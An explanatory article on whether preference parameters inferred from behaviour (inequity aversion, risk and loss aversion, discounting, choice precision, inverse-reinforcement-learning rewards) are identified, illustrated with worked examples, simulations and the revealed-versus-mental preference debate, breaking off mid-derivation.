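# Identifiability of human preference parameters inferred from behaviour

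## What a preference parameter is and how it is estimated

A preference parameter is a number in a utility function that represents how strongly a person weighs something, such as risk, delay or another person's payoff. The utility function gives each option a score, and the theory assumes that people always, or mostly, choose the option with the higher score. Economists fit these functions to choices in experiments and markets, and psychologists fit similar ones to gambling and learning tasks. Machine-learning researchers infer comparable functions from human behaviour or ratings so that a trained system can act on them. Readers usually take the coefficients as measures of what people want, but whether they should depends a good deal on how the coefficients were estimated.

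### From one choice to a coefficient

Suppose an experimenter offers a person two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One gives 5 dollars to each, written (5, 5) with the chooser's own payoff first. The other, (8, 2), gives the chooser 8 and the stranger 2. The person picks (5, 5). Somebody who cared only about money would have taken the 8, so the utility function needs something besides the chooser's own payoff. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, added two terms:

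$$U = x_{own} - \alpha \cdot \max(x_{other} - x_{own},\, 0) - \beta \cdot \max(x_{own} - x_{other},\, 0)$$

The envy coefficient α multiplies the shortfall when the chooser has less than the other person. The guilt coefficient β multiplies the advantage when the chooser has more. An equal split has no shortfall or advantage, so (5, 5) is worth 5. The split (8, 2) leaves the chooser 6 dollars ahead and is worth 8 − 6β. If the chooser prefers the equal split, then 5 > 8 − 6β, so β > 0.5.

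At this threshold of β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, because giving it away costs 1 and closes the gap by 2. At β = 1, the same person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt found that implausible and assumed that β is below 1. They also assumed that β is not negative. They believed that some people do enjoy being ahead, but left them out because such people would hardly affect the outcomes of the experiments at issue. They set no upper limit on α but assumed that it is at least β, on the grounds that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would be willing to pay a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

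The choice of (5, 5) carries no information about α, because neither option gives the chooser less than the other person. To learn about α, we could ask whether the chooser would turn down 2 dollars out of 10 when refusing leaves both people with nothing. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing is worth 0, so a refusal implies that α exceeds one third.

The choice also doesn't show that the person dislikes inequality. Suppose an altruist always puts weight w on the stranger's money and 1 − w on their own, whoever is ahead. The altruist values (8, 2) at 8 − 6w, which is the same expression with a different letter. To tell the two accounts apart, we need a different menu. An altruist with w above 0.5 would choose (0, 10) over (5, 5), but a person who dislikes inequality would not.

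Problems of this sort are why Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, a review of the field, call the classic bargaining and sharing experiments a poor tool for pinning down the properties of these preferences. They want many menus in which one person alone decides the division and the cost of helping or hurting the other changes from menu to menu. (Their review, which reports average estimates consistent with both envy and guilt, also writes the model differently, with α as the weight on the other person's payoff. Envy then appears as a negative α. A coefficient copied from one paper into another without its formula can easily end up with the wrong sign.)

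### Risk, losses and delay

Coefficients for other motives work similarly. For risk, a common choice is to value an amount of money x at x raised to the power 1 − r, where r is the risk-aversion coefficient (this simple form applies when r is between 0 and 1). At r = 0, the second hundred dollars is worth as much as the first. As r rises, extra money adds less value and gambles become less attractive. A person who takes 30 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing must have an r above roughly 0.42. At r = 0.5, that gamble is worth the same as 25 dollars for certain.

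A loss-aversion coefficient measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. It is written here as κ because λ, the symbol many papers use, also stands for something else. If utility is otherwise linear in money, a person who refuses a coin flip that wins 15 dollars or loses 10 has a κ above 1.5. Without that assumption, a person with a strongly curved utility function and no loss aversion might refuse the same flip.

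For delay, the usual coefficient is a discount factor δ, which reduces the value of a payoff for each period of waiting. Choosing 100 dollars today over 110 in a year implies a δ below 0.91, but this too assumes that utility is proportional to money. If the same person has r = 0.5, the choice implies only that δ is below about 0.95, so an error in estimating risk aversion causes an error in estimating patience. Economists usually trace this model to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility, and the theory of choice over time came out of that attempt.

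### Choices with mistakes in them

People who face the same two options twice do not always give the same answer. An analyst therefore needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumed rule by which preferences produce choices, errors included. The most common one is the logit rule. For two options A and B it puts the probability of choosing A at

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (U_A - U_B)}}$$

Here λ is choice precision, or how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. (Some papers use the inverse, so that a larger number means more errors.) At λ = 0, every option is equally likely to be chosen. For somebody with β = 0.6, (5, 5) has a utility of 5 and (8, 2) has a utility of 4.4. This person picks the equal split about 65% of the time with λ = 1 and about 95% of the time with λ = 5. For longer menus, the probability of choosing an option is e to the power λU for that option,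 divided by the sum of the same quantity over all options. Using this rule means assuming, before looking at any data, that people err often when two options are close in utility and seldom when they are far apart, which is plausible.

The analyst then estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood. For trial values of β and λ, the analyst calculates the probability that the rule assigns to each choice the person made and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of the data under those values. A computer tries other values, keeps the ones that raise the likelihood, and stops when it cannot raise it further.

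Suppose the person chooses between (5, 5) and (8, 2) ten times and takes the equal split eight times. The best-fitting values are those that give the equal split a probability of 0.8, such as β = 0.6 with λ = 2.3, or β = 0.8 with λ = 0.77. The likelihood is therefore the same for a moderately guilt-prone person who chooses with some care (the first pair) as for a much more guilt-prone person who chooses carelessly (the second).

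### When data fix the number

Repeating that question ten thousand times would establish the 80% very precisely, but a whole curve of pairs would still fit, because the parameters are not identified. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a parameter as identified if, given the model, it is uniquely determined by what unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. Identification comes before estimation because, if two values of a parameter imply the same distribution of data, no statistical method will reliably find the true one, however large the sample. The fitting program may still print a number, and a reader could not tell from the number alone that anything was wrong.

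Offering the same person a different menu does help. Suppose the choice is (5, 5) against (6, 2), where the equal split costs the chooser less money. The pair with β = 0.6 now predicts the equal split 96% of the time, and the pair with β = 0.8 predicts it 84% of the time. With enough repetitions of both menus, only one combination of β and λ fits the choices. This works only because the formula fixes the weight on the chooser's own money at 1. Without some such anchor, no data could separate the scale of utility from λ. The result also assumes that the logit rule is right and that the person is equally careful on both menus. Lewbel insists that identification always needs a model, even in a pure experiment, so "the data identify β" is short for "the data identify β under a list of assumptions".

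Data often narrow a parameter down without determining its exact value, in which case the parameter is partially identified. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, use the term "identified set" for the values that the data and assumptions allow. If a chooser who makes no mistakes picks (5, 5) over (8, 2), β is above 0.5. If the same person picks (8, 4) over (5, 5), then 8 − 4β is more than 5, so β is below 0.75. The identified set is everything between 0.5 and 0.75, and repeating the two questions would never narrow it. With only the first question, the set would run from 0.5 to 1, and its upper end would come from Fehr and Schmidt's assumption rather than the person's choice.

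Kline and Tamer regard such ranges as the normal result of many standard research designs. Narrowing the range to one value often requires further assumptions that the design does not justify, which makes the result less credible. New data can also narrow it to one value, where researchers can collect them. Researchers who report a single risk or fairness coefficient per person have nearly always added assumptions, if only about the shape of the utility function and the error rule.

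### Reward functions

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when an agent takes a sequence of actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and the theory assumes that the agent tries to maximise the long-run total, usually discounting later rewards. In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

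Suppose a driver regularly goes the long way round to avoid a school. A researcher might write the reward for a trip as minus the minutes spent, minus some weight w each time the car passes the school. The researcher would then estimate w much as an economist estimates β, often using the logit rule for the driver's errors. The weight w is a preference parameter like any other, but estimating it is harder because each turn changes which turns come next. The researcher has to assume something about how far ahead the driver plans and what the driver believes about the roads, and a wrong assumption about either can distort the estimate of w.

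### Three different doubts about a coefficient

When an analyst reports β = 0.6 for a person, identification is the question of whether the person's choices, given the model, determine that number. Analysts can often answer it with mathematics or simulation before anyone collects data.

The estimate may also differ next month or in another game, since a parameter can be perfectly identified in each of two sessions and still differ between them. Fehr and Schmidt themselves gave a reason for caution. Their formula compares the chooser with the other people in the experiment and treats equal payoffs as the fair benchmark, which they thought natural for strangers who enter a laboratory as equals. They left whom people compare themselves with elsewhere as an empirical question.

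In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise most approaches to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, for treating preferences as fixed targets to infer. They cite research in which hunger and arousal change people's impatience and attitude to risk, and in which people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments, so it gives a reason to measure the stability of preferences but does not measure it.

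Finally, β may represent a dislike of being ahead that caused the person to pick (5, 5), or it may only describe that choice. How much the difference matters depends on what a preference is, and economists and philosophers disagree about that.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

On the behavioural reading, a preference is a pattern in what somebody chooses. This reading goes back to another article by Samuelson, from 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson considered utility unobservable and wanted to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950. Although the programme was meant to do without utility, Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Isaac observes in lecture notes that by 1947 Samuelson had already accepted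 that his approach and the utility approach could complement each other.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer are among the most outspoken modern supporters of this reading. They write that a coefficient of risk aversion "can only be revealed through choice behavior" and that a physiological examination will not find it (quoted in the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, 2015).

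On this behaviourist reading, the requirements for a coefficient are fairly weak. The person's choices must be consistent enough for one utility function to fit them, and the fitted function should predict what the person picks from untried menus. β need not correspond to anything in the person's head. If two sets of coefficients predict the same choice from every possible menu, a behaviourist can use either. If they agree only on the menus in the experiment, the behaviourist has a problem too, because the two sets predict different choices from some untried menus.

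On the mental reading, preferences are real states that help produce choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) compares them to electrons, which physicists count as real although nobody observes them directly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", meaning a person's own ranking of the alternatives, all things considered.

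Beck sets out two arguments that have persuaded most philosophers of economics to side against the behaviourists. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, anyone who infers a taste for wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Similarly, a person who picks (5, 5) because they expect the stranger to find out and retaliate may feel no guilt about being ahead. The second argument is that if a preference is just a pattern of choices, citing it as the cause of a choice amounts to saying that the person chose something because they chose it.

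Defenders have answers to both arguments. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that the modeller must describe the options partly by reference to the chooser's mind, but argues that preference itself can remain behavioural. On that view, Sam chose something that seemed to be avocado. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies to the second argument that a theory can explain by unifying, without citing causes. Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both camps and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many different underlying causes. Beck finds the defences unconvincing, and the debate continues, with Thoma (2023) disputing the other side's account of idealization in *Reply to Hausman*.

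Under the mental reading, a coefficient must meet much stricter requirements. If β measures a dislike of being ahead, it should change when that dislike changes, but not when only the wording or order of the options changes. Evidence other than choices, such as self-reports, also becomes relevant. Two different sets of coefficients that predict identical choices are conflicting claims about a person, and at most one of them is right. A failure of identification therefore leaves a factual question unanswered, whereas a behaviourist would deny that there is any such question.

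A model can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what the person wants. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person who, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always acts so as to get as little as possible of what he or she wants. Because these choices are perfectly consistent, an analyst could identify every coefficient, find it stable for years, and predict the person's behaviour without error, yet infer the exact opposite of the person's wishes. Rubinstein and Salant acknowledge that this case is extreme, and they also give a milder one. Somebody who receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes the top one has revealed a preference for the top of the pile, but an observer who knows only the names will record a preference for candidate A.

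Fehr and Schmidt's coefficients fall somewhere between the two readings. They describe people as disliking inequitable outcomes, which is a motive. But they left other people's intentions out of the formula to keep it simple, and noted that it could still capture them implicitly. Someone who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 because the offer was an insult will therefore get a high α, which may predict their next refusal well even though they didn't refuse out of envy.

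## What single choices can identify, in theory and in simulation

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each choose between (5, 5) and (8, 2) thousands of times, and each takes the equal split 70% of the time. Under the logit rule, choice precision times the utility difference equals the log odds of the choice, meaning the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.847. The utility difference is 5 − (8 − 6β), which comes to 6β − 3. So for both of them

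$$\lambda(6\beta - 3) = 0.847$$

Many pairs of values fit, as in the earlier 80% example. Ana might have β = 0.6 and λ = 1.41, while Ben might feel more guilt (β = 0.9) but choose less carefully (λ = 0.35).

A second menu again distinguishes Ana from Ben. When the choice is (6, 6) against (8, 2), the utility difference is 6β − 2, and under the logit rule, Ana takes the equal split 91% of the time and Ben 77%. The new menu makes the equal split worth one dollar more to each of them, so the log odds rise by λ, which is 1.41 for Ana and 0.35 for Ben. The analyst can therefore calculate λ from the rise in log odds, and then β from the 70% share.

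### Coefficients and their units

Since λ is a response per dollar, its size depends on the unit in which the analyst records money. In cents, Ana's λ would be 0.0141. Her β would still be 0.6, because β is a ratio of two amounts of money.

A λ estimated at one level of stakes is also a poor guide to behaviour at another. If we multiply every payoff by ten, Ana's λ of 1.41 implies that she takes (50, 50) over (80, 20) 99.98% of the time. Real people probably don't become that consistent when the sums are larger. If Ana still took the equal split 70% of the time, her fitted λ would be 0.14. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) makes the general point that choices carry information about precision only through its product with utility differences. An estimate of precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of utilities and the convention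 that fixes their scale.

Units can also mislead a reader about preferences. Many statistical programs set λ to 1 and estimate a separate weight for each payoff term. For Ana, such a program would print 1.41 for her own money and 0.85 for guilt about being ahead. For Ben, it would print 0.35 and 0.32. A reader who compared 0.85 with 0.32 would wrongly conclude that Ana feels more guilt than Ben. Dividing each person's guilt weight by their weight on money gives 0.6 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, which correctly shows that Ben feels more guilt.

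The loss-aversion coefficient κ has a similar problem. If every option on a menu is a loss, κ and λ both multiply the whole utility difference, so the choices determine only their product. If every option is a gain, κ doesn't appear. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that only mixed gambles, which set a possible gain against a possible loss, can identify loss aversion. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of risky choices by people and language models, drops κ from its main model. It fits one precision for gains and another for losses, then treats their ratio as a stand-in for loss aversion. The data can determine these parameters, but a high ratio could also come from choosers who take more care when they stand to lose.

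### Choosing an option more often without preferring it

So far we have assumed that somebody who takes the equal split more than half the time prefers it. The logit rule guarantees this only because it assumes that errors are equally likely to favour either option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without that assumption, somebody can choose one option more than half the time and still prefer the other.

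Suppose a person's valuation of the two options varies from one occasion to the next. On 70 occasions out of 100, the equal split seems better by 1 unit of utility. On the other 30, (8, 2) seems better by 4 units. This person takes the equal split 70% of the time, yet on average it is worth half a unit less to them than (8, 2). If the variation comes from misperception that averages out to zero, they prefer (8, 2) and mostly choose against their own preference. (If the variation consists of real changes in taste, it is less clear that the average deserves to be called the preference.)

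Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that an analyst can infer nothing about preferences from choice frequencies without assumptions about the noise, and can "learn" anything with suitable ones. They cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who analysed one data set in two ways. When they assumed that the noise had the same spread in every choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard model in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. When they let the spread vary, no alternative improved on expected utility.

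Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. Psychologists have found that people generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other, both in judgements with a correct answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and in matters of taste, such as favourite colours. In the example above, the person's choices of (8, 2) would be quick, because on those occasions it seems much better. If those choices are slow instead, (8, 2) probably seemed only slightly better, and the 70% share does indicate a preference for the equal split.

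To make this exact, let x be the option that the person chooses with probability p, more than half the time, and let y be the other. Let F_x(t) be the fraction of x choices that the person has made by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then x is worth at least as much as y to this person, whatever the shape of the noise. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to read. Whatever deadline we impose, the person must have picked y no more often than x by that deadline. Somebody who makes all 30 choices of (8, 2) within a second and all 70 choices of the equal split after three seconds fails the test, because at two seconds the count is 30 to 0. The analyst then draws no conclusion.

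If Ana's choices pass, the analyst can conclude that 5 is at least 8 − 6β, so β is at least 0.5, without using the logit rule. This gives only a lower bound on β, which more menus would tighten. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can also infer preferences between options that the person never compared. If the person chooses z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then x is probably closer to z in value than y is, so the person prefers x to y. If the noise has the same form in every choice, response times also give exact choice probabilities for new pairs. In the published version of *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) report "remarkable prediction accuracy".

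Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their test recovers every preference correctly when a logit model, or any other model with symmetric noise, generated the data. But the test replaces an assumption about noise with one about time. Random variation in timing is harmless, but the test could go wrong if a person badly wanted the 8 dollars and hesitated out of embarrassment, since the slow choice would make a strong preference look weak. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, have since extended the approach to the preferences of groups in surveys. Machine-learning researchers have also tried response times in models that predict human ratings.

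### Tastes and beliefs

Ana and Ben know exactly what each option pays. But in many experiments, and in most of life, the outcome depends on something the chooser has to guess. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness.

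Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows how weak that inference is. He imagines proposers with one of two utility functions. A selfish proposer cares only about their own payoff, and a fair-minded one cares about the product of the two payoffs. Each proposer also holds one of three beliefs about the chance of acceptance. With 10 dollars to divide, the best offers are:

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
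|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at an offer of 0 to 100% at 5 dollars | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Rises from 0 at an offer of 0 to 100% at 5 dollars | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rises from 0 at an offer of 0 to 100% at 10 dollars | 5.00 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish. The two selfish types offer 5 dollars because they expect the responder to reject any lower offer. Someone who saw only the offers could not tell them from the fair-minded proposers, no matter how many offers they saw.

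Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds that implausible, because a student wondering how much a degree will raise their income faces the same inference problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. A wrong assumption about beliefs can badly distort the inferred preferences. Manski showed in earlier work that if students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that the students don't care about earnings at all.

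Manski prefers to ask people directly for their beliefs, as probabilities. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did this with the ultimatum game in a large representative sample of the Dutch population. Their model predicted choices much better, both within and outside the data used to fit it, when it used stated beliefs than when it assumed that players' beliefs were correct. An earlier version of the study, *Actions and Beliefs* (2005), also found less noise when it used stated beliefs. Some of what looked like careless choice apparently came from the analyst's wrong assumptions about what people expected, which is another reason not to read λ as a personal trait. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities when they are unsure, but he warns that predicting behaviour in a new setting may require knowing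 how people would form beliefs there.

Another possible remedy is to add gambles with stated probabilities, so that beliefs no longer matter for those choices. Helzner tested this with simulated choosers. When all the choices involved unknown probabilities, the fit recovered choice precision well but could hardly separate beliefs from utilities. The gambles with stated probabilities identify the utilities in theory, but at realistic sample sizes they reduced uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% compared with the same number of ordinary choices. Helzner didn't select the gambles to be as informative as possible, so better-chosen ones might help more.

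### Risk aversion inside a logit rule

Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that, in the standard models, a higher coefficient of risk aversion may not make a person less likely to gamble, though it should.

Suppose a person chooses between 400 dollars for certain and an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing, and values money at x to the power 1 − r, as before. A person who makes no mistakes takes the gamble if r is below about 0.24. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, the person takes the gamble 99% of the time at r = 0.2 and only 1.5% of the time at r = 0.5, as expected. But the model predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more often again, 11% of the time at r = 0.7 and 31% at r = 0.9, which is about twenty times the rate at r = 0.5.

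The cause is again the units of utility. As r approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and all positive sums have nearly the same utility. At r = 0.5, the certain 400 dollars has 4.2 units more utility than the gamble, and at r = 0.9 only 0.8 units more. With λ fixed, a smaller difference makes choices more random. People with r = 0.28 and r = 0.66 both take this gamble about 8% of the time, so that rate would not determine r even if the analyst knew λ.

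Apesteguia and Ballester favour a random parameter model, which puts the randomness in r instead of in the utilities. For each choice, the person draws a value of r from a distribution around their typical value and then chooses without error. The person takes the gamble whenever the draw falls below 0.24, which becomes less likely as the typical value rises. If the draws have a standard deviation of 0.3, a person with a typical r of 0.5 gambles 20% of the time and a person with a typical r of 0.9 about 1% of the time. Apesteguia, Ballester and a co-author (2024) have since developed a model of this type for people who differ in both risk aversion and patience.

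Random parameters have two drawbacks. If every value of r ranks two options the same way, as with 100 dollars for certain against 90 for certain, the model implies that nobody ever picks the worse one, but people sometimes do by mistake. Random parameters also produce the lopsided utility differences that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn about, so an analyst who uses them can't also assume symmetric noise in utility.

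The remedy also does not seem to suit every preference. *Estimation of social preferences in generalized dictator games* (Breitmoser, 2013) compared error models on two large sets of choices in which one person alone divided the money. Models with random utilities sorted people into types robustly, while models with random tastes did not. I see no contradiction between the two findings.

The Fehr–Schmidt utility of an option is linear in β, so under the logit rule a higher β always makes Ana more likely to take the equal split. The problem that Apesteguia and Ballester found in models of risk therefore doesn't arise.

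### Parameter recovery

An analyst can look for many of these problems before recruiting anybody by simulating choices from known coefficients, fitting the model to those choices, and comparing the fitted coefficients with the true ones. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, explains how to do this check, which is called parameter recovery.

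For Ana, the analyst would set β = 0.6 and λ = 1.41 and have a computer draw 20 answers to each of the two menus, with probabilities of 70% and 91% for the equal split. One run might produce 14 equal splits on the first menu and 18 on the second, and fitting the model to those answers gives β = 0.60 and λ = 1.35. Another run might produce 14 and 16, which gives β = 0.76 and λ = 0.54. A count of 16 or lower on the second menu comes up about one time in nine. If the counts are 14 and 14, the extra dollar seems to have had no effect, so the fitted λ goes towards zero and β towards infinity. Unlimited answers to these two menus would determine both parameters, but 40 answers are far too few.

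The analyst repeats this for many simulated people with different coefficients and plots the fitted values against the true ones. A weak correlation or a consistent bias means the experiment is too small or, often, the code has a bug. The guide also recommends checking whether the fitted parameters correlate with each other when the true ones do not, because such a correlation shows that a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another.

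How well a fit recovers parameters also depends on the range of values simulated. With Ana's β, she takes (5, 5) over (8, 2) more than 99% of the time whether λ is 10 or 20, so no realistic experiment with that menu could tell the two values apart. In the guide's example, a simulated learning task with 1,000 trials, the fit recovered precision well between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. When precision was outside the range, the fit also recovered the learning rate, which is how quickly a person updates expectations after each outcome, less accurately.

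### Simulations of prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, is the most prominent model of risky choice. In this model, people value gains and losses separately, give losses extra weight and distort probabilities. In a common version, a gain of x is worth xᵃ and a loss of x is worth −κxᵇ.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, found that this model can produce loss aversion without the loss-aversion coefficient, κ. For example, if the exponents for gains and losses, a and b, are both 0.8 and κ is 1.5, a gain of 20 dollars is worth 11.0 and a loss of 20 dollars is worth −16.5. The loss is still worth −16.5 if κ is 1, meaning the coefficient adds no loss aversion, and b is 0.935. For losses between 10 and 30 dollars, the values under these two settings differ by at most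 about 10%. It would therefore be very hard to distinguish a person with κ = 1.5 from a person with κ = 1 in an experiment with losses in that range.

*The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* (Spektor and Kellen, 2018) describes κ and b as extremely hard to recover for this reason. Nilsson and colleagues dealt with this by requiring b to equal a. This makes κ much easier to estimate, but if a person's utility curves differently for losses than for gains, the fitted κ will also reflect that difference.

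Even the simplified model's parameters are hard to recover. Spektor and Kellen left out probability distortion and simulated people accepting or rejecting 64 coin flips, each with a possible gain and loss. They measured recovery by the share of variance that the true and estimated values had in common, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over their conditions, this was 0.30 for loss aversion, 0.11 for curvature and 0.02 for choice precision. In a favourable case, where the fit assumed the right distribution of coefficients in advance, it reached about 0.75 for loss aversion and 0.42 for curvature, but only 0.07 for precision. Curvature and precision trade off because a larger exponent increases all utility differences, and lower choice precision (λ) can largely offset that increase.

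In the favourable case, Spektor and Kellen's 95% intervals contained the true values only about 60% of the time. Correctly computed intervals must do so 95% of the time on average if the simulated people come from exactly the distribution that the Bayesian fit assumes. Spektor and Kellen attribute the shortfall to trade-offs between parameters, but trade-offs should widen the intervals without reducing their coverage. Their fitting program may not have worked as intended, in which case 64 coin flips might support somewhat better recovery than they report.

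How precisely a parameter can be recovered also depends on the person's true value. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, compare the problem to guessing the temperature from whether it is snowing. Snow helps to distinguish 30 from 40 degrees Fahrenheit, but not 60 from 100. They simulated choices between 200 pairs of gambles, with everything fixed except the exponent *a*. Estimates were tight for people with *a* = 0.8 and much more scattered for people with *a* = 0.2. Strongly risk-averse people are the hardest to measure because, in that range, utility differences are small and choice probabilities barely change. The same effect caused the problem with the logit rule at *r* = 0.9.

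Adding motives to a utility function makes recovery worse too. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, the correlation between true and recovered parameters fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. The study's model-selection criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, selected a model with seven. The correlation for that model was 0.63 overall and 0.71 for envy. This means that about half the variation in estimated envy reflects real differences between the simulated people and the rest is error, even though the simulated people follow the model exactly.

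### Better menus and pooled estimates

The most direct improvement is to ask more informative questions. Ana is indifferent between (8, 2) and an equal split of 4.40 dollars each, so she would choose each half the time whatever her λ. An experimenter who adjusts the equal split until she chooses it half the time can infer that β = 0.6 without knowing λ, provided the noise is symmetric. Choices from menus near that point provide almost no information about λ, however, so the experimenter also needs menus further from it.

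Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, used this approach for gambles. Participants made 90 choices, from which a program estimated where each was indifferent, and then made 120 more around those points. Tailoring the menus matters because no fixed set suits everybody. When Sloman and colleagues picked the 200 pairs of gambles that best distinguished low values of a, estimates improved for simulated people with a = 0.2 and a = 0.5 but became slightly worse for those with a = 0.8.

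Collecting more data of the same kind helps only to a limited extent. Spektor and Kellen also simulated a learning task with 100 trials. Doubling the trials raised recovery of precision from 0.52 to 0.62. Keeping the 100 trials but also showing the payoff of the rejected option raised it to 0.64. Even with 2,000 trials, the plausible values for precision still covered a third of the range the model allowed.

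Hierarchical estimation gets more information from the same answers by fitting everyone at once. It estimates how a coefficient varies across the group and pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when their own answers carry little information. The simulated Ana who gave 14 and 14 equal splits would get a high but believable β instead of an infinite one. Nilsson and colleagues recommended a Bayesian version for prospect theory, and Balcombe and Fraser (2025) developed a more flexible one in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports significantly more reliable estimates for individuals than other common methods.

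Pooling works best when the menus are informative but each person has answered too few of them. It can't create information that the menus lack. If everybody had answered only the (5, 5) against (8, 2) question, a hierarchical fit would still return an estimate for each person, but the analyst's starting assumptions would determine where on the curve it fell. Spektor and Kellen tried a related method that takes the expected distribution of coefficients from an earlier data set, and found no consistent benefit. When the earlier group differed from the new one, recovery could get much worse. Pooling also makes people's estimates more alike, so one participant's coefficients may predict another's choices fairly well. Mkrtchian and colleagues therefore checked whether each person's own estimates predicted their later choices better than other people's did.

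All of these simulations are limited because the same model generates the data and fits them. *Ten simple rules* calls successful recovery a best-case scenario for this reason. Recovery shows that the estimator works if the model is true, but real people may not follow the model. For example, the altruist described earlier, with w = 0.6, would answer both of Ana's menus just as she does, and the analyst would report β = 0.6 with an excellent fit.

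A wrong assumption about the error rule can be just as hard to detect. Suppose Ben, whose β is 0.9, pays more attention when the equal split is larger, so that his λ is 0.35 for the choice between (5, 5) and (8, 2) but 0.66 for the choice between (6, 6) and (8, 2). He then takes the equal split 70% of the time on the first menu and 91% on the second, as Ana does. An analyst who assumes a constant λ will estimate his β as 0.6, and a recovery study that makes the same assumption will not reveal the error.

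## What behaviour over time can reveal about goals

The choice between (5, 5) and (8, 2) doesn't affect later choices, but many decisions change what the person can do next. Somebody who takes a job in another town gets a salary and a new set of employers, neighbours and commutes to choose from later. An analyst has to work out how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from what it leads to. The analyst usually can't determine this from behaviour in one fixed setting, even with unlimited observations and exact knowledge of how the person decides.

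### Two workers who behave alike

Suppose Carla and Dan work for a firm with two offices, A and B. Every morning, each either stays at their current office or moves to the other one. Over many years, both stay half the time, whichever office they are at.

The usual model of such workers extends the logit rule to sequences. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, where the state here is the office. An action also leads to a next state s′, and V(s′) is the value of being there, meaning everything the worker can expect from then on. Machine-learning papers write the discount factor as γ instead of δ. The full value of an action is

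$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')]$$

where E averages over the states to which the action might lead. The worker chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is the inverse of choice precision (τ = 1/λ), so a higher temperature means more random choices. In this model, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}$$

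This is more than the value of the best action there, because the model gives planners a bonus for varying their actions. The denominator in the choice rule therefore equals e to the power V(s)/τ. Substituting this and taking logarithms lets us solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s')]$$

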